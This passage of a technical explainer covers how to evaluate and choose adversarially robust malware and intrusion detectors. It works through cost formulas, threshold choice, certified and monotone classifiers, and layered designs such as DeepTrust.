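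The results fit a forest that labels nearly every altered flow benign. Benign flows make up 66,299 of the 246,283 test flows, so labelling everything benign would give 26.9% accuracy and a weighted F1 score of about 0.114. The reported F1 score was 0.116. Raj and colleagues say that benign classification failed too, which is hard to reconcile with these totals unless they mean that its precision was low. Larger budgets hardly changed the accuracy, as one would expect if nearly all the attacks were already labelled benign.

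Attack strength doesn't explain the disagreement. Raj and colleagues attacked a neural network and transferred the altered flows to the forest, rather than attacking the forest directly. At a budget of 0.01, FGSM left the neural network at 95.5% accuracy. In the November study, transferred attacks with budgets up to 0.5 had almost no effect on the forest.

Other differences remain. Raj and colleagues used a different dataset, one random seed and twelve classes, and they didn't round whole-number features after the attack. Retraining their forest without the identifier, ports and timestamp would test the explanation directly.

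### A fair comparison with λ = 0

Even when an attack works properly, the robustness may come from adversarial training rather than the penalty. To find out, a developer needs a second network trained in the same way but with $\lambda=0$, using the same architecture, normalisation layers, training data and training attack. Comparing the penalised network with an undefended one can't separate the two effects, as ADV_NN's results showed.

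In methods such as TRADES, where the altered copy appears only in the penalty, setting $\lambda=0$ also removes adversarial training. The comparison network's training must then include the ordinary classification loss on altered inputs.

Both networks should also get the same total computation. If the penalty needs an extra pass through the network, the comparison network can use that time for more training or a stronger attack. The developer should tune both equally thoroughly on validation data, because trying twelve settings for one network and only one for the other favours the first.

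Several seeds are necessary because a single run can be misleading. In the November study, the transformer caught 88.2% of flows from an unfamiliar botnet with one seed and none with the other four. Suppose a penalty lowers the miss rate by 3, −1, 2, 4 and 0 percentage points across five pairs of networks. The average improvement is 1.6 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.0 to 4.2, so the penalty may have had no effect.

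Finally, each network needs its own threshold, chosen on clean benign validation files to give the same false-positive rate. The attack should count as successful when a malicious file's score falls below that threshold, even if its predicted probability of being malicious is still above 50%. AUC can't replace this comparison. In the November study, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.949 on port scans left out of training but caught only 10% of them at the 1% false-positive rate.

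### Numbers to look for

A paper that proposes a feature-consistency penalty for a security classifier should report at least these numbers, for both the penalised network and its counterpart with $\lambda=0$:

1. The miss rate on unaltered malicious inputs and the measured false-positive rate, with thresholds set for the same target.
2. The miss rate on altered malicious inputs at those thresholds, counting an input as missed if any attack succeeds.
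3. The budget, number of steps, step size and number of random starts for each attack, with results for twice as many steps and for larger budgets.
4. Separate miss rates for white-box PGD, a gradient-free attack, a transfer attack and an attack on the penalised features.
5. The spread of the differences between the two networks over at least five seeds.
6. The share of altered inputs that satisfy the known constraints on real files or traffic, and the miss rate on those inputs alone.
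7. The miss rate on attack families left out of training, if the paper says that the detector can recognise new attacks.

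## Choosing a detector when missed detections are costly

One missed piece of ransomware can shut down a company, while a false alarm may take up only a few minutes of an analyst's time. This difference seems to favour the most robust detector available, but the choice also depends on how common malware is, how much of it attackers alter, and how many false alarms the security team can handle.

### Putting a price on errors

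The expected cost of running a detector on one file is

$$\pi\big[(1-q)\,m_0 + q\,m_1\big]\,C_m \;+\; (1-\pi)\,f\,C_f$$

The base rate $\pi$ is the share of all files that are malicious, and $q$ is the share of malicious files that attackers have altered to evade detection. The detector misses a share $m_0$ of unaltered malware and a share $m_1$ of altered malware, and its false-positive rate is $f$. A miss costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$.

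Suppose a mail service scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Detector A misses 1% of unaltered malware and 95% of altered malware. Detector B, which is more robust, misses 4% and 40%. The expected numbers of misses are then

$$\text{A: } 10 + 940q, \qquad \text{B: } 40 + 360q$$

The two detectors miss the same number of malicious files when $q$ is about 5.2%. If they have the same false-positive rate, B is the better choice whenever attackers alter more than that. At $q = 20\%$, A misses 198 malicious files and B misses 112.

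Suppose B has a false-positive rate of 0.5% and A has one of 0.1%. With 999,000 benign files, B raises 4,995 false alarms and A raises 999. B avoids 86 misses but raises 3,996 more false alarms, or about 46 for each miss avoided, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 46 times as harmful as a false alarm. At $q = 10\%$ the ratio would have to exceed 143, and at $q = 50\%$ only 15. When $q$ is below 5.2%, B makes more errors of both kinds, so no ratio would justify choosing it.

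The base rate matters just as much. If 10,000 of the million files were malicious, B would avoid 860 misses at $q = 20\%$ and add about as many false alarms as before, fewer than five per miss avoided. Laboratory test sets usually contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic, which makes false alarms look less important. For example, ADV_NN's precision of 0.83 and recall of 0.98 were measured on flows of which roughly 64% were attacks. At a base rate of 0.1%, with its estimated false-positive rate of 35%, only about 0.3% of its alarms would be real attacks.

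The share of altered malware, $q$, is hard to measure. A team that uses A and has a true $q$ of 20% would catch 792 unaltered malicious files and 10 altered ones. Altered files would make up 1.2% of the malware it catches, so the team might wrongly conclude that it doesn't need B. The choice of detector may also change $q$, since attackers have more reason to alter malware when the detector is easy to fool. Calculating the cost for a range of $q$ values is safer than relying on a single estimate.

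Altered malware may also do more damage, because an attacker who takes the trouble to evade a detector may have a valuable target. If each altered file that gets through does five times as much damage as an unaltered one, the break-even share falls from 5.2% to 1.1%.

### Moving the threshold

Detectors A and B can each run at many thresholds, so comparing them at only one threshold each can be misleading. The table gives two invented thresholds for each detector, including the original one.

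| Detector | False-positive rate | Miss rate, unaltered | Miss rate, altered | Misses at q = 2% | Misses at q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict threshold | 0.1% | 1% | 95% | 29 | 198 |
| A, lower threshold | 0.5% | 0.5% | 85% | 22 | 174 |
| B, strict threshold | 0.1% | 9% | 60% | 100 | 192 |
| B, lower threshold | 0.5% | 4% | 40% | 47 | 112 |

At $q = 20\%$, most of B's advantage comes from its lower threshold. With both detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, B has only six fewer misses than the other detector. Lowering B's threshold prevents another 80 misses but adds about 50 false alarms for each one prevented.

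At $q = 2\%$, A misses fewer files than B at either false-positive rate. If a miss costs more than about 580 times as much as a false alarm, the team should lower A's threshold rather than switch to B. A high miss cost is therefore a reason to accept more false alarms, but accepting them from A, the less robust detector, may prevent more misses.

If a detector's probabilities were accurate, the best threshold would follow directly from the two costs. Raising an alarm is worthwhile when $p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f$, which means

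$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

When a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the team should raise an alarm if the probability of malware exceeds about 1%. But a network trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign files overestimates that probability when only one file in 1,000 is malicious. Correcting for the base rate raises the threshold on the network's output to about 91%. This correction fails for altered malware, because the attacker has deliberately lowered the network's output. The team should instead choose the threshold with the lowest total cost on validation files, including altered ones, weighted to match the expected traffic.

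The formula also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, which is no longer true when analysts don't have time to check every alarm. At $q = 20\%$ and its lower threshold, B raises 5,883 alarms, of which 888 are real. If analysts can check only 2,000 alarms and pick them at random, they will find about 300 of the real ones. A raises 1,801 alarms at its strict threshold, so analysts can check them all and find 802 real ones. Analysts would normally check the highest scores first, which helps, but altered malware is likely to be near the bottom of the list.

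### Guarding only malicious files

Since attackers usually alter only malware, a developer can apply adversarial training and the consistency penalty to malicious files alone:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big) + \mathbb{1}[y=\text{malicious}]\,\Big(\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,D\big(z',\mathrm{sg}(z)\big)\Big)$$

The factor $\mathbb{1}[y=\text{malicious}]$ is 1 for malicious files and 0 for benign ones, so benign files contribute only the ordinary classification loss. This also saves time because there is no need to run PGD on them. The stop-gradient prevents the penalty from pulling clean malware's features towards those of its altered copy.

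Even this version penalises changes that make malware look more malicious, which do no harm. A penalty on the logit $s$ could ignore them:

$$\max\big(0,\; s(x)-s(x')\big)^2$$

If the clean file has a logit of 2 and its altered copy has a logit of −0.57, the penalty is 6.6. If the copy has a logit of 3, the penalty is zero, whereas an ordinary squared-difference penalty would be 1.

Altering only malware during training can cause false alarms on harmless padded files. If every padded file in the training set is malicious, the network may learn that padding is a sign of malware. The developer can reduce this risk by making random edits of the same kind to benign files. One-sided training is also subject to the limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved.

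Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, put the costs of different mistakes directly into the training loss. Their method relies on certification, a mathematical guarantee that no change within the perturbation budget can alter the verdict. For each input, it computes a lower bound $J(x)$ on how far the correct class's score stays ahead of another class's under any permitted change. If $J(x)$ is positive, the verdict is safe. For a malware detector, the loss would be

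$$\frac1N\sum_{i}\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x_i),y_i\big)+\frac{\alpha}{N_m}\sum_{i\,\text{malicious}}\ln\!\big(1+C\,e^{-J(x_i)}\big)$$

where $N_m$ is the number of malicious files, $C$ is the cost of letting an attacker disguise one, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. With $C = 1$, a file with $J = 2$ adds 0.13 to the sum and one with $J = -1$ adds 1.31. With $C = 10$, the first file adds 0.86, so training keeps pushing for a wider margin even though the file is already safe.

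Zhang and Evans tested the idea on images rather than malware. In the experiments most like malware detection, they guarded one class against being mistaken for any other. The baseline is a network trained to be robust for all ten classes. Robust error is the share of images in the guarded class without a robustness guarantee.

| Guarded class | Clean error, all classes | Robust error, guarded class |
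|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2 | 3.39% → 2.91% | 14.34% → 3.68% |
| Handwritten 8 | 3.39% → 3.37% | 22.28% → 5.75% |
| Dog | 31.80% → 30.69% | 57.20% → 28.90% |
| Truck | 31.80% → 31.55% | 35.60% → 15.40% |

Robust error fell by half or more, and clean error didn't rise. However, the baseline's loss has no separate term for clean images, which may explain some of the difference in clean error. Averaging error over ten classes could also hide an increase in other images mislabelled as "dog", the equivalent of false alarms. The networks were small, and the perturbation budget for photographs was only 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

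### A certificate for one class

It is much easier to compute a guarantee for one class if the network's score is a convex function of its input. The graph of a convex function never falls below any of its tangent lines, or tangent planes when there are many inputs. The gradient at a malicious file therefore limits how far any change can lower its score. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, use this to guarantee a malware verdict against every change $\delta$ with

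$$\|\delta\| < \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_*}$$

where $g$ is the score, positive for malware, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the norm that pairs with the one used for the budget. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient.

Suppose a file has a score of 2 and each of its 100 input features has a gradient of 0.1. The gradients sum to 10, so changing each feature by less than 0.2 (2/10) cannot make the file look benign. Benign files have no similar guarantee, because a convex score can rise far above its tangent.

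The network is convex if the weights between its hidden layers are never negative and it uses the same simple nonlinear function as the network in the first example. Weights attached directly to the input can have either sign. The restriction still limits what the network can learn, because if it labels two vectors benign, it must also label every vector on the line between them benign. When Pfrommer and colleagues trained such a network to tell cats from dogs, it reached only 73.4% accuracy even on the training images. They proved that a convex network could classify all of those images correctly, so the low accuracy was a failure of training. They got better results by adding each pixel's distance from the average as an extra input.

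The alarm threshold also affects the guarantee. Adding 1 to every score in the example would raise the guaranteed budget from 0.2 to 0.3, but more benign files would have positive scores and trigger false alarms. With a large enough increase, the detector would have a perfect guarantee but be useless, because it would label every file malicious. Pfrommer and colleagues compared methods at the threshold where both classes have equal clean accuracy, which a security team would be unlikely to choose.

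Pfrommer and colleagues ran one of their tests on malware, but the task was to distinguish one malware family from others rather than malware from benign files. Computing a guarantee took about 3 milliseconds per file, compared with almost two minutes for a common method that classifies thousands of noisy copies of each file. The guarantee covers a certain number of changed bytes. They call this mainly illustrative because reordering a program's instructions can change many bytes.

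### Detectors that additions can't fool

Attackers can add content to a program more easily than they can remove it, and monotone detectors exploit this. A monotone detector's score never falls when an input feature increases. If additions can only increase features, an attacker cannot get a flagged program past the detector by adding content, however much they add, so the protection requires no perturbation budget.

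*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves this and a kind of converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a suitable change of features followed by a monotone classifier. Finding the right features is the hard part. For example, adding strings to a file can't reduce the number of strings in it, but adding bytes of one value reduces the share of every other value.

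The first networks used 40 hand-picked features that attackers would struggle to reduce, such as the number of sections in the file. A monotone network using these features resisted every attack in the tests, but its AUC was only 69.0%. An unconstrained network with the same features also resisted every attack and had an AUC of 89.9%, so the monotonicity guarantee lowered AUC by 20.9 percentage points.

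Their second detector, ERDALT, learns suitable features from examples of attacks. Each example gives a perturbation vector, the altered program's input features minus the original's. If an attacker replaces a call to the Windows function CreateFile with a call to the equivalent CreateFileEx, one count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1, so their sum stays the same. ERDALT has a linear layer that can learn such sums, and training penalises the layer whenever a perturbation vector lowers any of its outputs. A monotone network then classifies the program from those outputs. Because the first layer is linear, the effects of several edits add up, so combining edits that each lower none of the outputs can't lower them either.

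The guarantee holds only for kinds of edits that appear in training, and only if an edit changes the features by the same amount in every program. Byte shares don't meet the second condition because adding a kilobyte changes them more in a small file than in a large one. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe ERDALT as empirically robust rather than certified.

The evaluation used eight black-box attacks on 200 malicious files per detector, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. Robustness in the table is the share of those files that no attack could disguise. All the detectors use EMBER features. "Safe features" are features whose values none of the example attacks lowered.

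| Detector | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network without the linear layer | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Linear layer with an ordinary network | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Boosted trees, no defence | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Boosted trees, adversarially trained | 97.6% | about 95% |
| Random forest, safe features only | 95.2% | 100% |

ERDALT beat the ordinary network on both AUC and robustness, but its AUC was 4.5 points below that of the undefended trees. Adversarial training made those trees almost as robust as ERDALT without lowering their AUC, and the random forest beat ERDALT on both measures. The monotone network without the linear layer was easier to evade than the ordinary network, which confirms that monotonicity helps little when attackers can lower feature values.

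Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, describe a monotone Android detector called MalSets. It uses multiple-instance learning, which treats each example as a bag of items and labels the bag positive if at least one item is. Here the bag is an app, and the items are text strings that name its permissions, function calls and other features. MalSets processes an app in four steps:

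1. A general text encoder turns each string into a vector, even if the string never appeared in training.
2. A small network converts each vector into 200 numbers.
3. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the largest number from any string.
4. It adds up the 200 results, using weights that are never negative, to get the malware score.

An extra string can raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. Suppose there are only two positions and an app's maximums are (3, 2). Adding a harmless library with the values (0, 5) changes them to (3, 5). With final weights of (1, −1), the score would fall from 1 to −2 and the app would evade detection. With weights of (1, 0.2), it would rise from 3.4 to 4. The detector therefore needs the restriction on the final weights as well as the maximums.

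Herzog and colleagues let attackers add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps to each malicious app. None of the five attacks evaded MalSets, a detector that restricts its final weights. Without that restriction, the white-box attack, APG, evaded the same detector 96.5% of the time.

The restriction reduces accuracy because a monotone detector can't treat anything as evidence that an app is benign. The next table gives F1 scores on unaltered apps over 30 months, during which each detector received 400 new labels a month. About a tenth of the apps were malicious.

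| Type of detector | Unrestricted | Monotone | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20.2% |
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 22.8% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37.2% |
| Neural network on fixed features | 37.5 | 13.1 | 64.9% |

MalSets loses the least, partly because it uses every string. If a benign app contains all the features that a monotone detector uses from a malicious app, the detector can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the benign one. Such a benign app existed for 32% of malware when the detector used only 10,000 selected features, but for 3% when it used all of them.

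These results can be used to estimate roughly when MalSets is worth using. F1 equals $2T/(T+M+F)$, where $T$ is the number of malicious apps caught, $M$ is the total number of malicious apps and $F$ is the number of false alarms. Altering malware changes only $T$. If attackers used APG on about 26% of malware, the unrestricted version would lose a quarter of its detections and its F1 would fall from 48.1 to 38.4. MalSets has the better F1 above that share. A team whose misses are unusually costly should compare the detectors using its own costs instead of F1.

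Regular retraining weakens the case for MalSets. When attackers altered every malicious app and analysts added some of the altered apps to the training data each month, the unrestricted version still scored 36.7. Its score fell to 30.3 when attackers also lowered their apps' scores far enough to avoid being chosen for labelling. MalSets scored 38.4 in both tests. None of the attacks removed or obfuscated features, and doing so could still lower the MalSets score.

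### Adding more layers

A security team can also combine several detectors and raise an alarm when any of them does. Two detectors that each miss 40% of altered malware would together miss only 16% if their misses were independent. In practice, an attack that fools one often fools the other, and the team has to handle false alarms from both.

*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, September 2026) compares 37 configurations of a three-layer detector. The first layer checks a file against known signatures, the second uses boosted trees for static analysis, and the third runs the program in an emulator and classifies its behaviour with a neural network. Every configuration had a false-positive rate of about 1%.

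The standard configuration runs the emulator on every file that the first two layers don't flag. This is slow, because most benign files go through all three layers. At an average of at least four seconds per file, a million files would take one machine more than 46 days. The other 36 configurations accept the static layer's verdict when its malware probability is below a cutoff $\delta$ or above $1-\delta$, and they were roughly ten times as fast.

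Ponte and colleagues measured robustness by the worst-case detection rate, the share of 700 malicious files that the detector still caught under every attack they tried. The standard configuration was the most robust in almost every test. The shortcut makes evasion easier because attackers can skip the emulator by pushing the static probability below $\delta$. They need to push it only below 3.7% at the largest cutoff tested, compared with 0.01% at the smallest. But robustness was highest at intermediate cutoffs, around 0.3%.

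The design that took the fewest resources to train also learned from fewer files, because each layer trained only on those the earlier layers hadn't classified. At the largest cutoff, it still caught about 96% of unaltered malware. But the emulator layer had only 3,373 training reports instead of 67,611 and stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two layers.

Signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks on the standard configuration when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. The attacks also slowed the detectors by making files larger and sending more of them to the emulator. None of the attacks targeted the emulator layer, so the worst-case detection rates are probably lower.

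*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) arranges neural networks in a sequence instead of averaging their outputs. The system won a competition for Android malware detectors that required a false-positive rate of at most 1%. It first scores each app with a strongly hardened network and flags the app as malware if the score is at least 0.78. Otherwise, it uses a second network with weaker adversarial training and a threshold of 0.5. If neither network flags the app, an anomaly detector determines whether the system accepts the second network's benign classification or returns to the first network with a threshold of 0.5.

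The two networks have the same design but are trained differently, so their internal features are dissimilar. This is meant to keep changes that fool one network from fooling the other. The table gives detection rates after an attacker changes up to the stated number of input features.

| Detector | False-positive rate | No changes | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
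| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| First network alone | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| Second network alone | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Linear detector (DREBIN) | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Used alone, the first network exceeds the 1% false-alarm limit. Raising its threshold could fix that but would lower its detection rates. DeepTrust has fewer false alarms and still catches more malware after 50 or 100 changes, so a difference in thresholds can't explain its advantage there.

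Part of the system's robustness may come from confusing the attacker, because the attack relied on the system's reported scores, and the score can come from a different network after each change. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues present this unpredictability as a strength, but an attacker who imitates both networks might get around it. The second network doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle, since on its own it caught only 4.3% of malware after 100 changes.

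Averaging two networks' scores also gave worse protection than using the networks in sequence. In one comparison, after 25 changes to the malware, the sequence caught 40.1% of it with a false-positive rate of 1.66%, a hardened network alone caught 31.4% with a rate of 1.06%, and the average of the two networks caught 21.3% with a rate of 0.52%. The detectors that caught more malware also had higher false-positive rates, so differences in thresholds could account for much of that result.

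The cost formula helps in choosing between DeepTrust and the linear detector. If a million apps included 1,000 malicious ones, and attackers had altered 20% of the malicious apps with 25 changes each, DeepTrust would miss about 287 and the linear detector 381. DeepTrust would also raise about 6,200 more false alarms, or 66 for each miss avoided. If attackers had altered nothing, it would raise almost 600 extra false alarms for each miss avoided.

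### Matching the design to the attacker

A symmetric consistency penalty makes most sense when attackers can benefit from errors in any direction. A classifier that traces malware to its makers has to protect every class, as does Magika, which identifies many file types. However, adversarial training at least doubled Magika's clean error rate. Attackers might also alter harmless files to get a competitor's software blocked or to swamp analysts with false alarms.

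For most malware and intrusion detectors, penalising only malicious inputs is a better starting point. It works when attackers can either raise or lower a feature, such as packet timing, which a monotone detector can't handle without new features. Its advantage over a symmetric penalty is plausible but unproven, so a developer should compare the costs of detectors trained with each penalty and with none.

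Certified methods are useful when the perturbation budget has a clear physical meaning, as it might when an attacker can shift a sensor reading only by a known amount. They are less useful for whole programs, because attackers can change a program a great deal without breaking it. A monotone detector is a better fit when attackers alter a large share of malware, mainly by adding content, and the team can't retrain quickly.

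Extra layers suit systems that can delay a file while they check it. A mail service can hold an attachment for several seconds while an emulator runs it, but a network detector that must block a connection immediately can't wait that long. If attackers alter little of the malware and analysts can label new files every month, an ordinary detector with regular retraining may cost less than any of these designs.
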